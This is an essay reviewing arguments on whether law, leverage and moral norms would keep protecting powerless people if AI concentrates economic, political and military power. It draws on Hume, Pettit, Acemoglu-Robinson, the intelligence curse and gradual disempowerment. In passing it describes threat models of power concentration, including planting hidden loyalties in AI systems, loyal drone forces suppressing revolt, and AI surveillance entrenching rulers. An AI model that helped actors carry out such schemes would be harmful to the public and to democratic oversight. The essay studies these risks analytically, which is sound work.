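# Can Social and Political Institutions Be Relied On to Protect the Powerless When AI Concentrates Decision-Making?

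## What it means for a society to protect people who have no power

Every society contains people who could not defend themselves if those in charge turned on them or neglected them. In modern democracies, votes, courts, welfare payments and shared moral norms protect these people to varying degrees. These protections developed while rulers and employers needed the cooperation of millions of others. Political philosophers and AI governance researchers now ask what would happen to these protections if AI let a small group run an economy, a government and an army with little human help.

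A woman in Britain whose disability keeps her from working, and who lives on Universal Credit, the state benefit for people with little or no income, has several protections. She can vote, and the law entitles her to the payment if she meets the conditions, so she doesn't have to ask for it as a favour. If the department stops her money, she can make it reconsider and then appeal to an independent tribunal. Thousands of officials carry out the minister's decisions, and some of them would object to an order to cut off disabled people, leak it, or carry it out slowly. Many people would also be angry on her behalf. Some countries put some of these protections in their constitutions. South Africa's guarantees lawful and fair procedure in official decisions, which would matter to the pensioner imagined in Mail & Guardian's *Digital ID and AI agents must never make South Africans invisible* (2026),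 who applies for a grant and whose biometric check fails.

The claimant has no way to hurt the people who decide about her. She has no job to walk out of, she pays little tax, and her vote alone will not decide a seat. The powerless, in this sense, are people who cannot impose serious consequences on those who decide about them. The word describes a relation more than a type of person. A hospital porter acting alone is powerless against the finance ministry, but much less so when the whole hospital walks out. A healthy, well-paid engineer would become powerless if nobody needed engineers, taxpayers or soldiers.

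Moral protection means the rules, payments and norms that stop stronger people from harming, robbing or abandoning weaker ones when it would suit the stronger to do so. The last condition matters because a rule against robbing people is easy to keep when nobody wants to rob them. A reliable guarantor is an arrangement that keeps protecting people even when those in control would gain by ending it. A generous protection can still be unreliable. Parliament could double Universal Credit next year as an act of charity, and claimants would have more money but be no safer. No arrangement holds against every temptation, so reliability depends on how large a gain the people in control would pass up, and for how long.

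### Leverage, law and moral conviction

A protection could rest on leverage, law or moral conviction. Leverage is the ability to win concessions by withholding something others need, such as work, taxes, votes or military service. Law gives people claims they can enforce through courts and officials without being strong themselves. Moral conviction is the belief, among people who could do harm, that they ought not to.

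The claimant's protections can fall under more than one of these headings. Her vote gives her a little leverage, and she holds it as a legal right. The tribunal is part of the law, but it has no police force of its own, so a ruling gets her money back only if officials carry it out. They may do that out of habit, belief in the rules or fear for their jobs. An official who refuses a cruel order acts on conviction, but the refusal matters only because the minister cannot manage without officials. The claimant also relies on other people's leverage. Workers and taxpayers have reason to want the benefit to exist because they might fall ill themselves, and governments have reason to listen to them.

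Everyone in the debate accepts that leverage, law and conviction all play some part, but they disagree about which of them protection mainly depends on. Some think law and conviction have only ever followed leverage, and would weaken once most people lost theirs. Others think that laws and habits, once they exist, can last without the bargaining power that produced them, or that enough people in control would go on caring. A rich democracy in ordinary times offers little help in choosing between these views, because leverage, law and conviction all favor protection there, and the claimant's monthly payment arrives whichever view is right. Testing the views requires cases in which one of the three is gone and the others remain, and two philosophers devised such cases long before anyone had to think about AI.

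### Hume's creatures and Pettit's kind master

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of Justice*, the third section of the *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), that justice owes both its origin and its merit to its usefulness. He was mainly concerned with the rules about property and promises. He changed one circumstance of human life at a time and asked whether the rules would still serve a purpose. If nature gave everyone more than they could want, nobody would bother to mark out property. Nobody calls it theft when people in a shipwreck grab whatever will keep them afloat.

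Hume imagined a species of creatures living among us, rational like us but so weak in body and mind that they could not resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. He thought our humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but justice would not. They would keep their possessions only by our permission, and our compassion would be the only check on what we did. Since using our power over them would never inconvenience us, rules to restrain it would be useless and would never be established.

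Hume predicts that restraints of justice do not take hold where nobody suffers for ignoring them. Readers need to consider this prediction even if they reject his view of what the strong owe the weak, as they may if, like many people, they see helplessness as a reason to owe more. His examples also raise a doubt about how much protection gentle treatment offers. Hume wrote that humans have this kind of power over animals, and that Europeans imagined they had it over the peoples he calls Indians. The Europeans threw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity", so compassion, the one check that should have survived, failed too. Women, however, commonly won a share in the rights of society, although men everywhere had the bodily strength to keep them without property. Hume's explanation, that women succeeded through social skill and charm, now seems dated. But it does allow for kinds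 of leverage other than force, presumably because men wanted something from women that force could not get them.

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the contemporary philosopher Philip Pettit describes much the same position and calls it unfreedom. He uses the Roman example of a slave whose kindly master never interferes with what he does. To the Romans, and to Pettit, the slave is still unfree, because he can do as he likes only while his master allows it, and the master could change his mind at any time. Pettit also imagines a row of open doors with a doorkeeper who might never shut one but could shut any of them at will.

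This condition is called domination, and *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) gives the fullest definition of it here. One agent dominates another person's choice when that agent has the power to interfere in it more or less at will, even if the power is never used. Interfering can mean removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or misrepresenting it. Pettit's modern example is an employer who could sack staff for speaking about politics but indulgently lets them speak at election time. In Pettit's terms, the staff have latitude but not liberty. The claimant would be in the same position if her income, however large, came from a rich donor or from a government that nobody could remove.

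According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, the remedy is to curb a master's arbitrary power or reduce other people's dependence on him, rather than try to make him a better person. In *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, an interview in the magazine Persuasion, Pettit applied this to welfare and work. He says people need unemployment insurance they can count on, so that they do not live on philanthropy. They also need laws against dismissal without cause, unions, and a habit of standing together. Pettit considers protection adequate when people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

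On Pettit's account, law is essential for settling which liberties everyone should have, but it need not be their only defense. He allows that social norms, the desire for esteem and the prospect of ostracism may be enough to keep richer people from using some of their powers. This depends on the rich caring what the people around them think. A small group that lived apart and sought esteem only from its own members would feel little of that pressure.

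Critics going back to William Paley in 1785 have argued that domination is just an obscure name for insecurity. They suggest that a slave whose master was certain to stay kind would lack nothing that deserves to be called freedom. Pettit answers that the slave would still have a master. This disagreement matters less than it might seem when judging a guarantor, because both sides need to know how firmly the kindness would hold, and kindness that nothing external enforces is unreliable when the master's mood changes or a new master takes over. Care is a harder case for the theory. Small children depend on their parents' goodwill, and few people would want to liberate them from it. Some severely disabled adults depend on carers just as fully and always will. Institutions can't abolish that dependence, so the most they can do is make the carer answer to somebody.

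Republican philosophers disagree about whom or what power must answer to, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Some hold that power stops being arbitrary once effective, publicly known rules control it, provided that the rules would keep working through a wide range of changes in circumstances. Others hold that the people under the power must control it themselves, directly or indirectly. A rule-bound government that its subjects could not influence might meet the first standard but would fail the second. Pettit adds the old problem of who guards the guardians, since a state strong enough to protect people from one another is probably strong enough to dominate them all. Republican writers have proposed different solutions, but they agree that no single person or body should rule.

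### How AI could concentrate decision-making

Decision-making becomes more concentrated when people need the agreement or cooperation of fewer others to act on a large scale. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, gives the most explicit account of how AI could cause this. It defines power as the ability to get the outcomes one wants, even when others resist, a definition adapted from the sociologist Max Weber. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), which tests how AI models respond to people seeking power, uses a similar one. Stead and Hobbs call concentration extreme when it combines acquisition, disempowerment and entrenchment: AI lets one actor or a small group gain enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the resulting order reinforces itself so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

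A few actors could acquire power by having better AI than everyone else. A country or company could build up such a lead gradually, or gain it suddenly if its systems began to improve themselves or if it hacked other people's systems, planted hidden loyalties in them or seized them by force. Actors could also acquire power by controlling hardware, which is already concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83% of the market for AI chips by value in early 2026, that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. An actor could also gain power from AI that everyone has, as when a government combines it with an existing security service.

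Widely available AI can also help the weak. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 possible cases, in 11 jurisdictions, of AI causing surges in demand on public services. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, blame AI-generated claims for most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. People who could never have afforded a lawyer can now use AI to write a coherent complaint. Governments can slow the surge most quickly by adding obstacles such as fees, but these could shut out the people who gained most.

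Disempowerment is the use of power against others. It can be political, through coups, the slow weakening of democratic checks or companies gaining control of public bodies. It can be economic, if income moves from workers to the owners of AI. Automated surveillance and policing could coerce people directly, and whoever controls the systems that supply their information could shape what they believe. Any of these might lead to a cut in the claimant's payment, or leave no one willing to report the cut.

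Entrenchment would make the loss hard to undo. Heads of state have always depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn against them, and company bosses have depended on boards and executives. Loyal AI systems could do these people's work, leaving the leader with nobody to persuade. Stead and Hobbs make the same point about everyone else under the heading of "human redundancy". People's labour, spending, military service and cooperation in government have given them a stake in the order they live under. Rivals might also never catch up with a self-reinforcing lead in AI, and values built into AI systems could outlast the ruler who chose them. A society might also come to depend on the systems too heavily to switch them off.

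This describes possible outcomes without estimating their probabilities, and Martorell and colleagues describe the existing work on people who use AI to seek power as largely theoretical. The definition also sets a high threshold, so moral protection for someone in the claimant's position can fail well before it is met. A government could abandon disabled people while the majority kept its wages, votes and comforts, and this would not be extreme under the definition.

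### How far work and decisions have moved to AI

By the autumn of 2026 AI had spread through workplaces without yet making many workers unnecessary. Gallup found in August that 16% of US employees used it daily and 53% at least a few times a year, while a survey covered by Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, put generative AI's share of all US working hours in May at 6.3%. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the expected mass layoffs did not happen. US employers announced 142,393 job cuts from January to November that they attributed to AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs*, but unemployment stood at 4%. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, raise the possibility that the effect is on people whom firms never hired. AI has changed government decisions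 less than governments' software purchases might suggest. US states are paying for AI to look for errors in food-stamp applications, as Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports, but staff at the US health department still have no AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, according to MeriTalk's *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services*. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the US Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts, while other agencies with limited staff are trying other ways to keep up. In Britain the department that pays Universal Credit is testing a model that picks out claims for review, and a spokesperson told IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* that staff will always make the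 decisions on them.

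## The view that protection lasts only as long as bargaining power

Some researchers think that governments and employers look after ordinary people mainly because they need them, and will stop when the need ends. On this view, benefits, courts and elections protect the claimant on Universal Credit because workers, taxpayers and soldiers could withhold their labour, taxes and military service. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people now do for pay, could leave those groups with as little bargaining power as she has, and then none of them would have stronger allies.

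The long history of states gives this view some support. States have existed for about five thousand years, and until about two centuries ago nearly all of them were dictatorships. Some ancient Greek cities were democracies, but the practice died out within a few centuries. In *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), a review of research on why democracies arise and survive, von Knebel argues that modern democracy grew out of unusual conditions that may not last. Its short record doesn't show that democracy is permanent or that it is about to end. Whether it lasts largely depends on why it spread when it did and whether AI would remove that cause.

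### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays, Drago and Laine argue that states, corporations and other large organizations care about people for two reasons. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they affect who stays in power, by voting or by threatening the regime. A government that relies on taxing people's work benefits from good schools, roads and reliable courts because these make people more productive. Educated people with incomes can then demand more from the government. Companies also treat skilled staff well when they are scarce. Silicon Valley firms have given engineers free meals and done their laundry, which adds little to revenue but may stop them from leaving for a competitor.

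Drago and Laine expect AGI to break this connection. Organizations that got their work and revenue from AI would lose their incentive to invest in people. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. A rentier state, which lives mainly on income from such a resource rather than on taxing its people's work, earns nothing extra by building a better school. Some of these states, including Norway and Oman, have still looked after their people well, so rulers can resist the incentive to neglect them. But Drago and Laine think AI would make that incentive stronger than oil does. Oil states still need people to run their ministries and armies, but AI could do that work too. Their rulers also have a reason to develop other industries because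 the oil will run out, while AI would keep improving.

People often reply that some jobs will always need humans. Most parents, for example, would want a human teacher for their children. Drago and Laine accept this but ask who would pay the teacher. If governments fund schools because educated workers pay more tax, they lose that reason when the workers lose their jobs, however strongly parents feel. This answer is fair, but governments also support people who will never work, like some of those on Universal Credit, and the hope of future taxes can't explain that. Presumably voters want it. For the curse to reach the claimant, governments would have to stop needing people's money and also stop fearing their votes and protests.

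Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of government revenue in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If governments came to depend on AI companies as much as these two depend on oil, they would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

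A well-meaning government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine worry that a country that did this would fall behind one that let its companies keep the money and build more AI. They concede that culture and institutions have a lot of inertia and that incentives do not decide everything, but they think incentives prevail in the long run, partly because states compete. In an example they borrow from the history of metalworking, bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot riders could fight with it, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. AI might be more like bronze if only a few people could fight with it.

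### Why elites gave people the vote

Economists have a formal account of how a threat from ordinary people can turn into lasting protection. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson set out to explain why nineteenth-century elites extended the right to vote to people who would probably use it to tax them, as Britain's did in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Earl Grey, the prime minister behind the 1832 reform, wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution" (quoted in von Knebel). But fear of revolution alone does not explain why elites gave up power, because they could have handed out money instead. Acemoglu and Robinson argued that the poor would not have trusted the money to keep coming.

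Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation in *Our Argument* (2006) depends on where political power comes from. De facto power comes from what a group can do to others by force, while de jure power comes from political institutions, as when a party governs because it won an election. A crowd that fills the capital has de facto power until it goes home, but if its members get the vote, they keep some power in the years that follow.

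Acemoglu (2024), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, a set of lecture slides, gives a simple version of the model. A rich elite governs a poor majority, called workers here. The workers can revolt, and a revolt always succeeds, but it permanently destroys a share μ of the economy's output. (The paper from 2000 uses μ for the share that survives, so high and low values swap meanings there.) The workers then divide what is left and the elite get nothing. If Y is total output, workers revolt when

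(1 − μ)Y > their present income.

If the elite take a share θ of all income, workers have (1 − θ)Y, and the condition reduces to θ > μ. This means workers gain from a revolt when the elite take a larger share of output than the revolt would destroy.

Suppose output is 1,000, workers earn 300 and a revolt would destroy half of everything (μ = 0.5). Workers would get 500 by revolting, 200 more than they have now. The elite would lose everything, so they have good reason to offer the workers a concession worth at least 200 a year.

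A promise to pay 200 a year would not be enough. Workers can organize a revolt only now and then, perhaps during a recession, and at other times μ is effectively 1 and revolt gains them nothing. When the danger passes, the elite have no reason to go on paying, and the workers know this in advance. Suppose the workers are dangerous one year in ten and the elite pay only in those years. To be worth 200 a year on average, each payment would have to be 2,000, which is twice what the whole economy produces. If the workers were dangerous every second year, payments of 400 would do, and the elite could afford them out of their own 700. (These figures count money in a distant year as fully as money now.)

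An occasional threat therefore forces the elite to extend the vote, while a frequent one lets them keep power by making payments instead. Acemoglu and Robinson use this odd result to explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, brought in a welfare state without extending the vote. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), which applies the same reasoning to the survival of capitalism, notes that Bismarck paid for social insurance while banning the party whose supporters he was trying to win over. It lists the vote, constitutional social rights and automatic stabilizers (payments that rise by themselves in a downturn) as ways to make a concession outlast the threat. Universal Credit is partly an automatic stabilizer, since more people qualify when jobs disappear.

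The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper on the prize, also concludes that in this model, if both sides could make binding promises, the elite would never extend the vote and both sides would be better off than without them. People get democracy in the model because they can't trust the elite to keep its promises.

Acemoglu and Robinson say that their model fits men's suffrage better than women's, which they link to changing gender roles as women entered the workforce. They also accept that changing values, rivalry within elites and pressure from the middle class probably helped extend the vote. If values played a part, bargaining power cannot be the full explanation. But women's entry into paid work gave them a kind of bargaining power too, so women's suffrage doesn't count clearly against the view.

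### What happens when revolt becomes hopeless

Now suppose that AI raises output to 10,000 and does all the work, so wages fall to zero. Machines also do the policing and fighting. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a dictator could build a force of drones and robots designed to be completely loyal, and use it to suppress uprisings. Let μ be 0.999. Workers would now get 10 by revolting, so the elite can prevent a revolt by paying them just over 10, about a thousandth of output. The workers' income would be a thirtieth of what it was before, although the economy would be ten times as rich.

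Every revolt in the model succeeds, so μ has to represent everything that makes revolt unattractive, including the chance of losing. A revolt against drones would not literally destroy 99.9% of the economy, but an uprising with one chance in a thousand of capturing an undamaged economy also has an expected yield of 10, even before counting deaths. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences interprets the deterrent to revolt similarly broadly, and says it is strong when an elite can respond with strong force or when people find it hard to organize.

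Lost wages and machine policing have very different effects in the model, as the table shows by changing one at a time.

| Who works, and who polices and fights | Output | Wages | μ | Yield of revolt | Payment that keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do both | 1,000 | 300 | 0.5 | 500 | just over 200 |
| Machines work, people police and fight | 10,000 | 0 | 0.5 | 5,000 | just over 5,000 |
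| People work, machines police and fight | 1,000 | 300 | 0.999 | 1 | none |
| Machines do both | 10,000 | 0 | 0.999 | 10 | just over 10 |

Workers who lose their wages but can still revolt as easily as before become more dangerous to the elite, because they have less to lose and more to seize. The elite would have to give them half of everything. In the rich automated economy, workers get less than their old 300 only if revolt would cost more than 97% of output. The prediction of neglect therefore depends on how costly revolt becomes, not on lost wages alone.

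Jobs matter more in real life than they do in the table, because the model leaves out strikes. People who run ports and power stations can bring down a government by stopping work. If machines took those jobs, revolt would become harder as well as more tempting. Automation could also give owners more reason to fear elections. Industrial owners could accept democracy partly because they could move their capital abroad if voters taxed it too heavily, as von Knebel explains, and because they gained from an educated workforce. If most people lived on state payments and a few lived on investments, voters would have more to gain from high taxes and owners would get much less in return.

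The model applies less clearly to countries that are already democracies. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that an elite cannot take the vote back once it has granted it. They acknowledge that coups happen, but say that excluding people becomes difficult once political parties have formed. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences adds that people in a democracy build up unions and other organizations that they would fight to keep, and have better control of the army than before. In a later version of the model, from 2001, elites can overthrow a democracy. The reasoning therefore shows why an elite with a machine army would not grant the vote, but it does not show that such an elite would emerge in a country where voters already choose the government, or that it could get hold of the machines.

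The argument is simpler for dictatorships. Threats of revolt pushed rulers in Oman and other Gulf monarchies to build welfare states. Drago and Laine argue that rulers with AI who did the same would still have no use for their people and could go back to repression later, breaking their promise as in the model. They also expect AI surveillance to find nearly all serious plots and cheap drones to defeat armed uprisings. They conclude that a country probably has to be a democracy already to escape the curse.

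Von Knebel makes a similar forecast but doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason for democracy. Countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic, and Libyans, who owned about 15 guns per 100 people, still needed NATO air power to bring down Gaddafi. This is weak evidence against Acemoglu and Robinson, since strikes and riots can frighten a government without many guns, and von Knebel acknowledges that a revolt can deter rulers merely because putting it down would hurt them. Von Knebel argues instead that rulers shared power because they needed willing soldiers, taxes for wars and educated workers, and that democracies lasted because they tended to grow faster, fight better and use information better than dictatorships. Automation could remove each of these advantages, for instance by helping dictators process information they used to miss. On this account, lost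 jobs weaken people directly, so protection could fade even in a country that had long faced no threat of revolt.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their protection without anybody intending it, whereas the elites in the arguments above know what they are doing. Kulveit and colleagues start from the view that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, though far from perfectly. People steer these systems openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. Someone can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas work for their own gain, and the buyer has money mainly because he or she works too. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unplanned influence is larger, and that people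 overlook it because nobody has lived in a society without it. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of both kinds of influence as AI replaces people in one role after another.

In their account of the state, the problem starts with tax. A government that taxes wages needs people who are healthy, skilled and in work. As AI systems produce more of the country's output, they also produce more of its tax revenue, so the government gains less from educating its people and more from the AI companies' profits. This is the same argument as the intelligence curse, except that no minister has to decide to neglect anyone. A finance ministry could keep doing its job sensibly while the people it used to depend on mattered less and less to the budget.

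The government also has ordinary reasons to automate its administration. AI systems work around the clock, cost less than officials and apply rules more consistently. They don't take bribes, build their own centers of power or object to policies on grounds of conscience. Politicians might ask them which laws to pass, how to draft those laws and eventually what existing law means. People could still ask for a decision to be reviewed, but the reviewers might need another AI system to understand how the first one reached it. A claimant might get her money sooner but not know whom to complain to if it stopped.

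Security changes in a similar way. A government today cannot treat its soldiers and police, or the part of the population they come from, too badly, because they might overthrow it or let others do so. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders. Automated forces would weaken both restraints. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state with advanced AI might be able to predict protests and stop them before they put any pressure on it. Many people would welcome the immediate results, which could include less crime and less petty corruption.

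Elections could continue through all of this, but politicians would depend on advice they could not check and on systems they did not understand, and they would lose less by ignoring the people who had elected them. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment. People could be comfortable, even richer than now, while having little influence over where their society was going. In absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms. The claimant might do well for years under the milder version, and her payment could even go up, but she and everyone else would be in the position of Pettit's slave with the kind master.

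The part about elections is the hardest to accept as it stands. If votes still remove governments, a party that promises higher benefits to a population without wages ought to win easily and have good reason to keep its promise. Kulveit and colleagues need a further reason why this would not happen, and they offer one in their discussion of how economies, cultures and states affect each other. Companies can use their wealth to influence both laws and opinions, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and AI could make them better at it. This is plausible, but it is a claim about persuasion and lobbying that could be false even if everything they say about tax and policing is true.

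Their point about state payments is stronger. Governments could respond to lost wages by sharing out the wealth AI produces, and people would be much better off than if governments did nothing. But people who used to fund the state would then depend on it for their income, which would give the state leverage over them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, since the remedy for a failing economy places more demands on a political system that is itself under strain. This doesn't mean governments should withhold the money, but a basic income could keep people fed without making their protection any more reliable.

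### Losing the ability to bargain

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, presents the gravest version as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome bad enough to prepare for. In it, governments exempt AI companies from ordinary rules because they want growth and fear falling behind China. The companies then absorb much of the rest of the economy and merge with the security services. The elites Carvalho describes are more hostile than the politicians in Kulveit's account. They come to see public education and welfare as costs with no return, undo the reforms of the twentieth century and withdraw from the rest of society. Yet Carvalho says they would get there through a series of short-sighted adjustments, without conspiring and perhaps with good intentions. Drift and deliberate neglect may therefore be stages of the same process, because people who gained power without planning to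 would still have to decide what to do with it.

One of these adjustments would affect the claimant directly. As people lost their jobs, income tax receipts would fall and more people would need benefits. The government would have to make up the difference by taxing the AI companies, and Carvalho expects the companies to ask for a say in how it spent the money. The companies would be much weaker if anyone could run AI cheaply. Carvalho thought this more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable low-cost model in January 2025. But an elite that needed nobody's work would still have no reason to pay for other people's schools, even if those people all had their own AI.

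Carvalho adds that people might become less capable, a danger that hardly figures in the intelligence curse. Forecasts usually compare AI with a fixed level of human ability. But people who expect a machine to outdo them may not spend years learning a skill, and young people would have fewer successful adults to learn from. AI could then reach the human level partly because that level had dropped. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that firms and workers may stop investing in skills well before machines can replace the workers. This would make lost leverage hard to recover. A country that regretted automating its civil service could not simply rehire people if nobody had trained for the work in twenty years.

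The game of Go gives a little mixed evidence on this. Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, lost 4–1 to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and later retired, saying that even the top human player faced an entity that no one could defeat. Other players studied the program's moves and got better. Carvalho reports that in 2023 one of them beat a leading program by exploiting its weaknesses. But Go players had an audience and a game they loved, and someone training to be a claims assessor might be less inclined to persevere.

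### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual change leave out how societies push back. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, each change makes the next more likely, nothing slows the process, and people only look on. Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. The people who lose their jobs to AI will often be skilled professionals, and Jedlička thinks they may be better placed to organize than those workers were. The same technology also may not have the same result everywhere, since the European Union has strong traditions of regulation and social security, while China's ruling party can control both the technology and what people hear about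 it. The mere expectation of AGI might cause an upheaval that changes or stops its development, which Jedlička calls a social singularity.

Kulveit and colleagues do describe a mechanism. They explain why firms and governments would adopt AI, why this would change what governments need, and why companies' money or competition between states could defeat attempts at correction. But they lack a proper account of the opposition. They mostly assume that AI-equipped police would contain it, so their argument, like the worked example, relies heavily on revolt becoming very difficult or dangerous.

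The best reply on their behalf is that opposition needs leverage too. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The screenwriters who struck over AI in 2023 could pressure the studios because the studios still needed scripts. Jedlička also grants that governments might suppress an uprising and emerge stronger for decades, and that societies could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest broke out. If it broke out after machines had taken over both the work and the policing, the protesters could have wide public support and still be unable to put much pressure on anyone.

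The criticism is stronger against the claim that disempowerment would be global and permanent. Resistance could begin early, while companies still need staff and politicians still need votes, and it could succeed in some countries and fail in others. Kulveit and colleagues answer that states that held back would fall behind those that did not, but they can't say how quickly, or whether a large bloc such as the European Union could hold back anyway. It is also unclear whether people would recognize the right moment to resist. Most workers and officials still have their jobs, so a strike in late 2026 could seriously harm an employer or a government, but most workers have not yet lost anything that would make them want to strike.

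## The view that law and political habit will outlast the change

An elite consists of people and companies that compete, sue one another and have reason to fear one another, although the argument from bargaining power treats it as one player facing everyone else. Its members need rules about property, contracts and violence even if they no longer need workers. Some researchers think these rules could continue to protect the weak, because the strong would find it hard to drop them for one group without weakening them for everyone.

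The economist Robin Hanson (2009) gave an early version of this argument, about robots, in *Prefer Law to Values*. Hanson asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would want a place that had a use for their skills, sold good things cheaply and kept theft and violence in check. They would be unlikely to look for a country whose people were sickly and stupid, or to choose one from a survey of national values. Retirees would care less about finding a use for their skills, since they would no longer be selling them. Hanson thought people would be in the retiree's position once robots had far outstripped them. They could live comfortably on what they owned, provided the robots kept the peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves. The argument works much the same way if the strong are a small class of people who own the robots.

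Hanson prefers law to shared values partly because law seems easier to arrange. He says in *Chalmers Reply #2* that proving AI systems and all their successors will stay benign would take very strict controls, while contracts between generations have many successful precedents. The researcher Katja Grace objects, in *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, that AI that wanted people to do well would be far better for them than AI they could only trade with. Both can be right, since law might protect people less well than shared values would but still be the protection they can get.

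### Why the strong might leave the weak alone

A majority could, in principle, kill or enslave the retired and save the cost of keeping them. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson gives two reasons, apart from affection, why it doesn't. Organizing the attack would be expensive, so the victims would need to own enough to make it worthwhile. Success would also make the next attack easier to organize, and members of the majority would begin to wonder who was next. Both deterrents are stronger when the intended victims live and work among everyone else, because they hear of the plan early, have friends and can suggest other victims instead. Hanson notes that violence is more common between groups that live apart.

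In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Grace describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated. Anyone who wants to end the commitment has to recruit actors who hold most of the power before the rest find out. Each person they approach has a reason to report them, since keeping quiet may also be punished. Most people could therefore be powerless and still be safe, as long as many powerful actors held one another to the law. But if three actors had as much power as everyone else combined, they could organize a takeover much more easily. The protection depends on how many actors hold power, and AI might change that number.

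It is hard to tell how much of today's safety comes from this mechanism. Nobody plots to rob left-handed people, but sympathy could explain that just as well as law. Grace suggests looking instead at people whom many others would happily rob, such as criminals and hated minorities. Grace's impression is that these people usually fare much better than they would without law, though Grace admits to not having studied this extensively.

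Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, applies the argument to Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win any war that followed. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because seizing Alaskans' property would make everyone else's look unsafe, and people who expect to lose what they have stop working and investing. The main evidence is War Communism, the Bolsheviks' attempt between 1918 and 1921 to take over industry, seize crops and end private trade. In an interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), Assadi says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation was not the only cause.

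The Russian example has a more basic problem, which is that the Bolsheviks took from peasants and factory owners who were producing food and goods. Taking from people who produce nothing would not reduce output in the same way. Filan suggested to Assadi that the useful could agree to take property only from the useless, so nobody useful would need to worry. Assadi replied that nobody can count on staying useful. An AI system that works today will one day be obsolete but still hold the property it has earned, so it would not want a rule that the obsolete lose everything.

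This reply may apply even better to human owners. In a fully automated economy, the rich would also do no necessary work and would live on their investments. A rule that idle people forfeit their property would affect them first, so they have good reason to oppose it.

This view has some historical support and a large exception. Assadi notes that some Indian royal houses kept their lands through British rule until 1948. But the United States made treaties with the Cherokee, and then Andrew Jackson's government took their land and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi argues that this was irrational, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and the wars that followed cost more. That may be true, but reliable protection has to work even when rulers miscalculate or hate. Assadi also told Filan that Thomas Jefferson had an earlier plan that was economically rational, though not necessarily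 just, which was to press the Cherokee into giving up most of their land in exchange for farm tools and training. So other groups' fear of being next may stop rulers from taking everything, but still let them take a good deal.

Filan also worried that one seizure of property could lead to others. If each of a hundred powerful actors independently had a 0.5% chance of seizing somebody's property, the chance that at least one would do so is about 39%, and the others would then have less reason to hold back. Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning, and suggested that the strong might police one another to keep the system going.

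The claimant on Universal Credit owns almost nothing. Property law protects her from theft, but it doesn't stop a government from cutting her benefit, which it can do without making shareholders fear for their shares. Many others are in a similar position. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Unlike Hanson's retiree, these people couldn't live on savings, so they would need someone to keep paying them.

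### Giving AI systems a stake in the law

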